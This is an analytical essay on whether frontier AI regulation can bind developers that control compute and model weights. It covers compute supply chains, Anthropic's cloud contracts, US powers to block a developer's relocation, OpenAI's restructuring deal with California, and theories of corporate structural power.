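# Whether Frontier AI Regulation Holds When Firms Control Compute and Model Weights

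## What it means for regulation to hold, and who controls compute and weights

Frontier AI regulation is the set of laws, agency powers and court rulings that governments use to try to control frontier models, the general-purpose AI systems that are among the most capable of their time. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build these models and hold the finished systems. They also use a large part of the world's compute, meaning the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. People who study the subject disagree about whether public rules can bind these companies, or whether the companies or governments will settle things by other means.

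Suppose a regulator concludes that a model gives real help to people breaking into computer networks, and orders the developer to change it before selling it any further. The European Commission, which gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models in August 2026, could issue such an order. The developer can comply or challenge the order in court. It can withhold the model from that market, from the public or from the regulator's inspectors. It can relocate its legal seat, staff or hardware out of the regulator's reach, although chips, power supplies and employees are hard to move. Or it can publish the model for anyone to download, after which changing the developer's own copy does not change the copies other people hold.

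Regulation holds when the resolution of a dispute meets three conditions, whether or not the regulator wins. A body with published authority must decide the dispute under a statute or rule that anyone can read. The losing side must be able to seek review by a court or another body with power to reverse the decision. Both sides must obey the result.

On that definition, regulation can hold even when the regulator loses. If the developer sues, the court finds that the agency exceeded its powers, and the agency drops the order, the case passes every test. An official who phones the chief executive and hints that government contracts depend on the change may well get it, but regulation has not held, because nobody made a decision under published authority and there is nothing to appeal. The tests therefore apply to governments as much as to companies, and can be tried on the US order of June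 2026 that took two Anthropic models offline. They measure only procedure, so a weak statute that every developer obeys without effort passes all three.

Two of the developer's options are hard to judge by whether the developer obeys the order. A company that stops selling a model in Europe has obeyed an order that covered sales there, but no European gets a corrected model, and the company may keep using the unaltered one for its own work. Publishing the weights is worse for the regulator, because even if the order still binds the developer and the developer is willing to follow it, nobody can carry it out on copies that strangers hold.

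Companies often try to shape rules, and most of them do so through accepted institutions such as legislatures and courts. A developer that lobbies a legislature into removing a clause is working within those institutions, even if it far outspends its opponents, because the legislature made the decision and can change it. A developer that files a lawsuit is also working within them, even if its main purpose is delay. But a developer that keeps selling the unaltered model after a final judgment against it is acting outside them.

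An implied threat to withdraw is an intermediate case. A chief executive might tell a parliamentary committee that the company is unsure whether it can stay in the country under a bill, and the committee might then soften the bill. This formally meets the tests of authority, review and obedience, but fear of losing the product may have determined the bill's content. Political scientists call this kind of influence structural power, and it can work without anyone making a threat. Much depends on whether officials have to explain the concession. If they put on record that hospitals would lose a tool they rely on, a rival company or a patients' group can dispute the estimate, and the threat becomes one argument among others. If they remove the clause without explanation, the case passes the test of authority only in form, and a reviewing court has little to examine.

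### Weights and compute

The model a regulator wants changed is physically a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, which are set by training. During training, a computer gives the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next piece with the real text, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this across trillions of pieces of text. Running the model, which engineers call inference, does not change the weights. The computer turns a user's request into numbers, combines them with the weights and produces an answer piece by piece. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model, with or without the developer's consent.

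A developer ordered to change a model can train it further, which alters the weights, or change the software around it, for instance by adding a filter that reads each request and blocks some of them. Adding a filter is usually quicker and cheaper than further training, but the filter works only on machines that the developer or a partner operates. Someone with a copy of the weights can run the model without it.

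A large model's weights are easy to copy. Developers of closed models seldom publish their size, so this example uses an open one. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the file is about 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a few portable disks and would take a little over six hours to transfer over a one-gigabit office connection. Developers can also store each parameter in half a byte or two bytes, so the file could be anywhere from 1.4 to 5.6 terabytes, which is still easy to copy. Running the model takes more hardware than copying it. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip of recent years, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just holding the one-byte version would take about 35 of them. A household could not afford that many, but a mid-sized company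 or a well-funded criminal group easily could.

Compute differs from model weights in its physical scale. Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by Elon Musk's company SpaceX, has more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia chips, according to International Business Times UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI ended 2025 with about 1.9 gigawatts across all the data centres it used, enough for roughly 1.5 million average American homes. At the same ratio, Colossus 1 could power nearly a quarter of a million homes.

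Large data centres are hard to hide. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry's hardware, finds them from satellite images and building permits, without any legal powers. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes its public database, which by September 2026 covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. That coverage is far from complete, but there is no equivalent method for finding model weights, which are files on a disk. A regulator with legal powers could also send inspectors to a data centre or cut its power. It could require checks on the chips themselves too, though that raises separate technical questions.

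So compute and weights give a regulator different kinds of leverage. Anyone with a few dozen chips can run one copy of a leaked or published model, but training its successor or serving millions of customers takes tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Whoever can deny a developer those chips can influence both its training and its large-scale deployment.

### From the foundry to the developer

Several different firms are involved in turning silicon into a working model. Phrases such as "the firms control the compute" obscure this. The first of these firms is TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, which makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Other companies design the chips. Nvidia's designs account for over 60% of the world's AI compute, Google's and Amazon's for much of the rest, and those of the Chinese company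 Huawei for a small but growing share.

The next link is the company that buys the chips and installs them in a data centre. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Of the five, only Google and Meta build leading models.

Most developers are at the end of the chain and rent their computing power. Their use is commonly compared in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) calculates these by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit calculations by that of Nvidia's H100, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million. Epoch AI estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's frontier laboratory just under 1 million,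 and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, about 615,000. These figures are rough. The 90% interval for Google DeepMind runs from 1 million to 2.5 million, because Google does not disclose how it divides its chips between DeepMind and other users.

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists Microsoft, Oracle and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's. Elon Musk's xAI was the only independent developer that owned most of its chips, and it has since become part of SpaceX.

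Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, with OpenAI alone using 10% to 15%. The rest goes to smaller developers, systems that choose advertisements and social media posts, and many other uses. The leading developers' share is rising, though. OpenAI has been quadrupling its computing power each year, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. If two developers that together held 20% of the total kept quadrupling their compute each year while the world's total tripled, their share would rise by a third every year, double in about two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. Epoch AI offers this as a naive illustration, and the industry would probably run short of chips or money first. Still, it suggests that figures for 2025 understate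 how much of the world's compute the leading developers use now.

### What Anthropic owes, and to whom

Anthropic's prospectus, filed in October 2026 before its stock-market listing in November, shows in unusual detail how a company rents compute on this scale. Hindustan Times reported from the filing that Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110.0 billion with Amazon over ten years and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI into 2029. Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* covers an earlier draft, which includes the terms for Google, Microsoft and the chip company Broadcom. Mint's *Explained* describes how Anthropic could get out of the Amazon contract.

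| Supplier | Commitment | Conditions | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 | Anthropic pays any shortfall; it can cancel only for a material breach by Amazon | Hindustan Times, Mint |
| Google | At least $111.1 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic pays any shortfall | Reuters |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion, November 2026 to May 2033 | Anthropic can cancel only for a material breach that Microsoft fails to cure | Reuters |
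| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion in equipment leases | Neither side can cancel except on default | Reuters |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice after early 2027 | Hindustan Times, International Business Times UK |

Anthropic's commitments have grown quickly. In May, Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month under the arrangement, according to SpaceX's prospectus, which Willison (2026) quotes. By October, it was due to pay about $3.1 billion a month from December. An amendment of 10 November put Anthropic's commitments to all suppliers at about $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, International Business Times UK reported.

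These contracts should make it costly for a developer to carry out a threat to leave a market during a dispute with a regulator. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from customers who pay by use, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* notes the company's warning that slower growth could strain its liquidity. If Anthropic pulled a model from a large market, it would lose the sales and still owe Amazon and Google their minimum payments.

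But Anthropic could bear the loss of one market for a while. It described itself in the prospectus as short of compute, with more demand than it could serve, so it could use the freed chips to serve customers elsewhere or for its own work. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that less than a third of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026 went on serving customers, and most of the rest went on training, research and running its models internally. The company also had $112.4 billion in cash at the end of June and another $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to figures that the newsletter writer Zvi quotes from the filing. Losing several markets at once would be harder to bear, with its bills still rising.

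The contracts also give other companies leverage over the developer. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with compute, sell its models to their own customers and develop models that compete with it. In the first half of 2026, 48% of Anthropic's revenue came through their cloud services, Mint reported. Amazon has put $13 billion into the company since 2023, but its stake cannot exceed 12%, its shares carry no votes, and it has no seat on the board. Any influence Amazon has over Anthropic therefore comes from supplying it with chips and customers. Reuters reported that Anthropic told investors its suppliers' incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own, and that it could suffer if they reduced, repriced or ended its access to compute.

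SpaceXAI is the least secure of these suppliers. It makes Grok, a rival to Anthropic's Claude, and in February Musk called Claude "misanthropic and evil". From early 2027 it could take back its capacity with three months' notice. But it will not do so lightly, because it would lose a lot of revenue. International Business Times UK reports that SpaceX drew 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue from a single unnamed customer, which Bloomberg, citing a person familiar with the matter, identified as Anthropic.

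Anthropic is trying to loosen these ties. It leases some chips directly and houses them in dedicated data centres that others operate for it. It also runs its models on chips from four designers (Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD) and is designing its own. Even with these measures, Anthropic still depends on TSMC, whose factories it lists among its vulnerabilities.

### The exception, and what control amounts to

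Google comes closest to owning the whole AI supply chain. It holds about a quarter of all the AI compute sold since 2022, and about three quarters of that is chips it designed itself, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. The other large owners rely mostly on Nvidia. Google also owns data centres, a cloud business and a frontier laboratory, so no outside provider can cut off Google DeepMind's compute to please a government or hurt a competitor.

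Even Google has no foundry and is short of chips. In June 2026 it agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for computing power from October until June 2029, about $30 billion in all, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026). About half of the compute Google devotes to machine learning goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as companies that pay to use Google's models. Epoch AI guesses that Google DeepMind gets slightly under half of the company's total.

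The company that owns the machines a model runs on also holds a copy of its weights, because the weights have to be loaded onto those machines. A developer that rents compute therefore puts its most valuable asset on another company's hardware. Sometimes that company also runs the service. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud, and OpenAI takes a share of the revenue but, as Epoch AI points out, has no operational control over the compute involved. The developer still decides, by contract, who may have a copy of the weights and for what purpose. This legal control gives strong protection against a supplier with a reputation to lose, but it is weaker than keeping the only copy in the developer's own building.

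A government that wants a model altered or switched off can therefore give orders to more than one company. It can order the developer to change the weights, or order the cloud company to stop serving them or to stop renting out chips for the next training run. The cloud company may have less reason than the developer to resist, since one customer's model is only part of its business, although it would risk losing revenue on the scale the table above suggests. A regulator's legal power to issue these orders depends on its statute and on where the company and the machines are.

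### Where the machines are

Most AI compute is in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and production data to estimate that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up there, about 10% in China (including Chinese-made chips), and some 18% elsewhere. Woodward and Rogoyski instead measure control of the computing power behind frontier systems, and put the two countries' combined share at about 90%. At least part of the gap between this figure and Epoch's roughly 82% probably comes from American companies' data centres abroad, which count as American only when measured by ownership.

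The Chinese share is the least certain because customs records are a poor guide to smuggled goods. Epoch AI separately estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in the country. Domestic production does not yet fill the gap. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. It also estimates that Huawei's large data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest data centre.

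Combined with the supply chain, this gives governments very unequal means of control. The United States has jurisdiction over the main chip designer, the five largest owners of compute, most of the machines and the developers that use the most compute. Taiwan has the foundry. The European Union has a detailed statute, a regulator that can enforce it and some of the remaining 18%. If the Commission orders a change to an American model, the people who would make the change and most of the machines they would use are in the United States. The Commission can most directly take away the developer's permission to sell in Europe.

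## The view that governments keep the upper hand because firms cannot leave

The United States government can do more to an American developer than shut it out of a market. The developer's offices and bank accounts are in the United States, as are most of its researchers and most of the machines it rents. Police there can enter its buildings, and courts can freeze its accounts. Some writers conclude that controlling a model gives a company little power against such a government, because a company has to be located somewhere and the state it is in can stop it from moving elsewhere.

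Technology analyst Ben Thompson put this view most bluntly in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, written in early 2026 while the Pentagon and Anthropic were fighting over limits on military use of the company's models. He thinks international law binds nobody, because no authority above states can enforce it and their relative power settles their disputes. Nuclear weapons change that power, so the United States can bomb Iran but not North Korea, which has them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson argues from this comparison that if AI will matter as much as nuclear weapons, a company that insists on deciding how the military uses its models is building a rival to the military. He thinks the dispute can end either with Anthropic accepting a subordinate place and leaving such decisions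 to Congress and the president, or with the government destroying the company or removing Amodei.

The economist Noah Smith reaches the same conclusion from the theory of the state in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*. A state needs a monopoly on force to enforce its laws and defend its people, so it limits the weapons that private citizens may hold. An American can own a gun, but not a nuclear bomb or a tank with a working main gun. Smith is a friend of Amodei's and dislikes how the administration behaved, but he thinks AI companies must either submit to this monopoly or try to overthrow the state.

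Both arguments depend on how powerful AI becomes. Thompson grants that current models clearly do not rival the US military, and Smith expects states to seek control once AI looks likely to become a weapon of mass destruction. Firms also have more options than Smith's choice between submission and revolt allows. Private companies build missiles and run nuclear reactors under licence and inspection without commanding an army or being part of one.

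Smith quotes an objection from the policy writer Dean Ball, who thought the Pentagon should have just cancelled Anthropic's contract. Ball argued that by threatening to ruin a supplier over its terms, the government told every company in America that its property was safe only while it did business as the state wished. Thompson could accept this, since he is predicting what states will do, not defending it. But Ball's point matters for whether regulation holds, because a company that gives in to a threat of ruin may have no government decision to appeal.

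The Strategist's *Pentagon–Anthropic brawl demands rethink of AI industry* argues that the state has a legitimacy a company cannot have, because a democratic government answers to all its people while a company answers mainly to its investors and customers. Even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote during the dispute that it might be better if governments ran the effort to build artificial general intelligence. This is a reason to want public authority to prevail, but it does not explain how a government would stop a developer that had decided to leave.

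### What a company would have to take with it

*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, considers a developer that moves abroad to escape American leverage altogether. Moving its headquarters would not be enough if the company still rented computing power from Amazon or Microsoft, because the US government could give its orders to those providers instead. To become independent, the developer would need to move its chips, employees, money and intellectual property, including the model weights.

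The chips fall under the Export Administration Regulations, the American rules on sending sensitive goods and technology abroad. Redwood Research reads these rules as applying even when a company ships its chips to its own building overseas, since an export does not require a sale. The president can tighten the rules without asking Congress, and the government has already used them to cut off the Chinese company Huawei.

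Redwood Research relies mainly on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act for the money and the weights. The act lets a president who finds an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad freeze assets and block transactions in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. A departing company could hardly avoid such transactions, because it would need a foreign landlord, a foreign bank and probably a foreign government's permission. The president could therefore use the act even against a company that left all its chips behind. Anyone who defied either law could go to prison.

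When export controls mainly targeted chips, it was unclear whether they also covered model weights. The government has since applied them to a model, in the June 2026 order that shut down Anthropic's Fable. The Oman Observer's *Battle with Anthropic is the start of a new conflict* attributes the order to fear of Chinese access.

Redwood Research names no law that would stop employees from leaving the country, and it accepts that individuals could probably take their private money with them. But it claims that staff would arrive without what they need to do their work.

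The company also could not leave secretly, because hundreds or thousands of people would have to coordinate the move and journalists would hear of it. Smugglers get chips out of the country in batches of a few thousand, but a frontier developer needs the equivalent of a million or more. Moving what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 would take almost 600 batches of 3,000 H100s. Most of those chips belong to cloud companies, so OpenAI would have to persuade Microsoft or Oracle to take part in the crime. Banks and shipping firms that helped would also face prosecution.

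The weights are the exception, because a file of a few terabytes can cross a border in an afternoon, before any official notices. Redwood Research answers that the government would find out later, when a highly capable model appeared abroad without any visible training run, and could then arrest the people responsible. The threat of arrest may well deter executives who have families and property in California, but an arrest would not recover the file. Whoever held the stolen file would still need a large supply of chips to build a working company.

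A developer might abandon everything and start again. Redwood Research thinks the company would then lose its place at the frontier unless it was already extremely far ahead. It would lose its American investors and bank accounts, and every international bank that wants to keep doing business in the United States would refuse it as a customer, making it difficult even to pay salaries. The government could also threaten to cut off American equipment and software to chip manufacturers that supplied the company. Its researchers' knowledge would probably not be enough for it to catch up with its competitors.

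### Slow departures, friendly hosts and willing presidents

The argument that firms cannot leave is strongest for a company that tries to leave all at once. Redwood Research compares such a move to Lockheed Martin suddenly announcing that it was moving to Canada, and expects the public uproar to push the president into drastic action. A company that left gradually would not cause such an uproar, because its departure would not happen on any single day.

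OpenAI might not have to export any existing chips to move most of its compute abroad. If it kept quadrupling its computing power each year and put every new chip in foreign data centres, three quarters of its compute would be abroad after one year and about 94% after two. Nobody could build foreign sites that fast, but the calculation shows that the location of today's chips may matter little in a few years, so the government would need to control the supply of new ones.

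The US government can limit how much of a developer's computing power is abroad, because it can refuse licences and put pressure on manufacturers, but so far it has not kept such a limit in place for long. The Biden administration issued a rule that required companies to keep at least half of their compute in the United States, and the government later rescinded it. Redwood Research cites the rule as a sign of political will, but its rescission is at least as good a sign that political will can fade.

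Redwood Research also concedes that it found no good estimates of where each developer's compute is. Epoch AI's estimate of the American share covers the whole industry, and one developer's share could be well above or below it. The essay's "probably" is a judgement, since it also gives no figures for the other quantities its conclusion depends on, such as how many months of progress a company would lose by leaving its assets behind, or how much a host government would have to spend to make up for them.

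The Gulf is the most obvious destination for a firm that leaves gradually, since Saudi Arabia and its neighbours have money and are building data centres. But a developer there would still need American licences to replace its chips. And if Thompson and Smith are right that no state tolerates an independent source of power on its territory, a Gulf monarchy will not either, and courts there would restrain it less. The company might get easier terms for a while, but it would still be under a government's control.

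An allied democracy would be a better refuge, but Redwood Research cites precedents for Washington putting pressure on its allies. The United States has pressed foreign banks to disclose the holdings of US persons, threatened allies to make them enforce chip restrictions against China, and used secondary sanctions to make European companies comply with its Iran policy. In each case, though, the ally was giving up something of moderate value to keep its access to the American economy. A frontier developer might be worth far more to its host, which could then be willing to bear more pressure. Even so, the host would have to find the chips, and a country that depends on American cloud companies for its public services would struggle to sustain a long dispute. Redwood Research expects Washington to limit the damage by prosecuting the company's leaders and cutting off particular services, without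 punishing the ally as a whole.

A company could also sue. Redwood Research thinks the courts would read "unusual and extraordinary threat" broadly. It also thinks the ruling against President Trump's tariffs, which he imposed under the same emergency statute, would not apply, because a tariff is a tax and a blocked transaction is not. That distinction seems right, but the statute also exempts "informational materials", and in 2020 a federal judge relied partly on that exemption to stop the first Trump administration from banning downloads of TikTok. A developer's lawyers would surely argue that weights are information. They would have a weaker case against the export rules, because Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the statute under which courts ordinarily review agencies. Even a company with a good case might not survive long enough to win, and it would lose much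 of what it was trying to protect if it could not pay its suppliers or train a new model for six months.

Political will is the premise that could fail most completely, because these laws allow the president to stop a company but do not require him to. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House called AI dominance a "national security imperative", and the government has bought a tenth of the chipmaker Intel. Yet the same administration moved to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, despite Amodei's protests. Redwood Research gives reasons to think the administration would treat a company's departure differently. Chip sales bring profits and jobs to American companies and can be defended as a way to keep other countries dependent on American technology. The government can also stop the sales later, whereas a company that has left is hard to bring back.

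These are good reasons, and a president who let a leading developer leave would suffer serious political damage. But they concern what presidents in general would want. A president might permit a partial move by a company close to the White House and refuse the same move to a company out of favour, and the statutes would allow both decisions. So the president can block an exit, but a developer cannot easily tell from the published rules when he will.

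The sharpest disagreement is over whether researchers could compete using only what they know. Redwood Research thinks that knowledge is too little. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former engineer at a frontier laboratory, argues that a handful of researchers can make the difference between leading and being in the middle of the pack, and that much of what they know isn't written down anywhere. Anthropic's history partly supports this, since its founders left OpenAI over disagreements about safety and their company reached the frontier. But they did so in the United States, with the backing of American investors and cloud companies, when training a leading model cost far less. Their success suggests that a team can do without its old employer's weights, but not that it can do without chips and capital, which are what Washington is best able to deny.

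Redwood Research is probably right that American developers could not leave the country abruptly, and that for the next few years they could not leave at all if a determined president opposed it. Its broader claim, that developers cannot use the threat of relocation to bargain, is true only of threats to leave the country.

### Leaving a smaller jurisdiction

A developer's threat to leave a state is more believable than a threat to leave the country. California cannot use national emergency powers to freeze bank accounts, and it cannot stop chips from being shipped to Nevada. A developer that moved from San Francisco to Texas would keep its weights, banks and cloud contracts, and would lose mainly the employees who refused to move. OpenAI's executives appear to have considered making such a threat.

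OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later set up a for-profit arm to raise money. By 2025 it wanted to restructure around a new for-profit company, and $19 billion of funding depended on the change. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, could sue to stop it or set conditions. A coalition of foundations, nonprofits and unions was urging California to act. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's leaders had discussed leaving California if the state put obstacles in the way (The Decoder, *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal*). The Journal relied on unnamed sources and called the idea a "last-ditch" option, SFist (2025) noted, and an OpenAI spokesperson said there were no concrete plans to move. Altman later wrote that he had told Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, that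 the company would not threaten to leave if the state sued it. The evidence is therefore stronger that OpenAI's leaders discussed leaving than that they threatened the regulator with it.

Bonta did not sue. On 27 October 2025 his office signed a memorandum with OpenAI that allows the restructuring on conditions (Office of the California Attorney General, 2025). The nonprofit keeps control of the new company, and its safety committee can halt the release of a model. OpenAI also agreed to keep both headquarters in California. The next day Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, announced that she had no objection either, after a review of more than a year. According to *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025), the review had secured structural reform and action on safety.

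Attorney General Bonta told Fortune (2025) that he had obtained a commitment that OpenAI would "remain right here in California". The commitment in the memorandum he signed is weaker, because it is subject to the directors' duties under Delaware law. A board that judged a move necessary to the company's mission could still approve one. The nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' written notice before it consents to moving either headquarters. He cannot veto the move, but the notice gives him time to go to court, and OpenAI has agreed that the Superior Court in San Francisco will hear any dispute under the memorandum.

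Moving its headquarters out of California would not have freed OpenAI from Bonta's supervision anyway. According to the memorandum, he supervises nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets in California, and OpenAI's nonprofit, a Delaware corporation, is already one of them. To escape his supervision, the nonprofit would also have had to move its assets and business out of the state, and Jennings would still have had authority over it.

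It is harder to say whether the talk of leaving got OpenAI better terms. San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General* criticizes the outcome in its headline. The memorandum opens with several clauses on OpenAI's value to the state, including thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars of economic impact a year. These have little to do with the law of charities, so their inclusion suggests that OpenAI's economic value may have influenced the deal. But OpenAI had made its largest concession, leaving the nonprofit in control, in May, four months before the reports of a possible move. California gave up its chance to block the plan and got a published agreement that a court can enforce. By the tests of authority and review, regulation held, although the state was bargaining with a company it badly wanted to keep.

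The European Union is in a weaker position than California in one respect, because an American developer can avoid its rules without relocating, by no longer selling there. Redwood Research's argument does not help the Commission with this, because the powers that keep a developer in the United States belong to the American president, who may not want to use them on the EU's behalf.

### Holding a company is easier than taking it over

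A government can stop a company from leaving and still not control what the company does. To control it, the government would need to own the company or compel it, and American law makes both harder than blocking an exit. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War. The Constitution also requires the government to pay for property it takes, and a frontier developer would now cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

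Title II of the Defense Production Act of 1950 let the president requisition property without a new statute. Congress let that title expire in 1953, together with the powers over prices, wages, labour disputes and credit, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. The remaining provisions let the government put its own orders ahead of those of a company's other customers and pay for new production capacity. Officials can use them to get steel or vaccines delivered sooner, but not to take over the factory.

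In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that if the company did not accept the military's terms by that Friday, the government could invoke the Defense Production Act and use its software without its agreement, according to Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026). In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein (2026) argued that whether the act allowed this depended on exactly what the government was demanding, and that the statute's ambiguities could favor either side.

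The government might ask for a model that Anthropic already sells, without the contract terms that restrict its use, which would resemble an ordinary order for an existing product. But jhallard points out that the model might still refuse some military tasks, because training has put the refusals into the weights. The government would then have to demand a retrained model, which does not yet exist. It is unclear whether the act can force a company to make a new product, even a ventilator or a mask, and an official cannot specify a new model's behaviour in advance the way he could specify a mask. No court settled the question, because by the end of the week the administration had apparently dropped the threat in favour of labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk, as Lawfare reported.

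The act is also temporary, so a president who relies on it needs Congress to keep renewing it, whereas he can tighten export rules or declare an economic emergency on his own. It lapsed in October and November 2025. During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new contracts that take priority over a company's other work, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) reports that Congress then extended the act to 30 September 2026. The service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes a bill that would add five years and change some of the powers.

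The practical difference is just as important. To block an exit, the government needs banks to refuse transfers and customs officers to stop shipments, which they can do without knowing anything about AI. To run a seized developer, it needs the researchers to keep working hard. In jhallard's scenario, the company delivers the retrained model but takes twice as long as usual. A few senior people resign, starting with those who cared most about safety, and their teams have to reorganise. Investors mark down the company's value, which makes it harder to pay for computing power, and the government steps in with loan guarantees and board seats. The government ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier.

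This is a thought experiment by someone with an insider's sympathies, and real researchers might stay for the pay or out of patriotism. But there is some evidence that money alone is not enough to build a leading team. Meta hired researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind with packages worth tens of millions of dollars, and it had still not caught up with the leaders when jhallard was writing. A government that merely kept a company from leaving would face the same problem, since the company's staff could still resign or slow down.

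That protection depends on developers needing their researchers, and developers are trying to automate as much research as they can. jhallard compares a laboratory with 200 irreplaceable people, which breaks under government pressure, to one in which 15 executives oversee largely automated research. The second looks more like a defence contractor, and Washington has decades of practice in managing those. Nobody knows how soon research will be automated to that degree, or whether it will be, but a government that expects it has a reason to keep the companies in the country until then.

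## The view that firms shape the rules through what they could withhold

The American officials who could stop a developer from leaving the country also want what it supplies, including investment, tax revenue and software for their own agencies. Many want to stay ahead of China too. Some scholars of business and government think this dependence matters more than any power to freeze accounts or block shipments. Officials who fear losing what a company provides may soften a rule while drafting it, so that the company can easily obey it. Such a rule passes the tests of authority, review and obedience, so evidence of this influence mostly comes from before the rule took effect.

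### Dependence without a threat

The political scientist Charles Lindblom gave the classic account of structural power in *Politics and Markets* (1977). Businesses in a market economy decide how much to invest, whom to hire and what to make, so jobs, prices and living standards depend on them. A government can forbid companies to do things but can rarely order them to invest, so it has to offer inducements. Voters punish elected officials for a recession, so officials give business what Lindblom called a privileged position, often before any company asks. In "The Market as Prison" (1982) he added that the punishment for an unwelcome reform is automatic. Each company invests less because its own prospects look worse, and unemployment rises without anyone intending to punish the government.

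The sociologist Fred Block explained in "The Ruling Class Does Not Rule" (1977) why this works even if business leaders have no common political plan. State officials need tax revenue and public support. Both depend on investment, which depends on business confidence, so officials avoid measures that would damage that confidence. Block thought that this dependence weakens in a war or a deep depression, when the state directs much of the economy or business confidence is already too low to fall much further. If Thompson and Smith are right that governments will come to treat AI as a weapon, developers could lose structural power just as their models become most valuable.

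The political scientist Pepper Culpepper showed that business power also depends on public attention. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), a study of corporate takeover rules in Europe and Japan, he found that managers usually got the rules they wanted while voters ignored the subject, but lost much of that advantage once it became controversial. He and Raphael Reinke later compared the American and British bank rescues of 2008. The American authorities could make even healthy banks accept public capital because those banks depended on the United States for their future income. In Britain, one bank that earned most of its revenue abroad refused, and the government had to give up its industry-wide plan. So a company can also use structural power deliberately, and its leverage depends on how much it needs the regulator's market.

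Structural power does not always prevail, since governments sometimes pass rules that business opposes. David Vogel's *Fluctuating Fortunes* (1989) describes a decade from the mid-1960s in which American companies lost one fight after another over environmental and consumer law. Vogel argued that this happened because the public felt confident about the economy and did not fear the cost. Officials' fear of losing what business supplies therefore varies, and anyone who claims that it weakened a particular rule has to show that officials felt it at the time.

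Arguments for lighter AI rules often rest on the risk of falling behind other countries. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has argued that delaying a release "even by a month" could cost the United States its lead. The Greek outlet Infocom reports that President Trump has also argued for lighter rules by citing the risk of China catching up. In Europe, a 2024 report commissioned by the president of the European Commission called the AI Act too complex and urged reform to protect the continent's place in a global AI race, according to *AI regulation*, by Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold.

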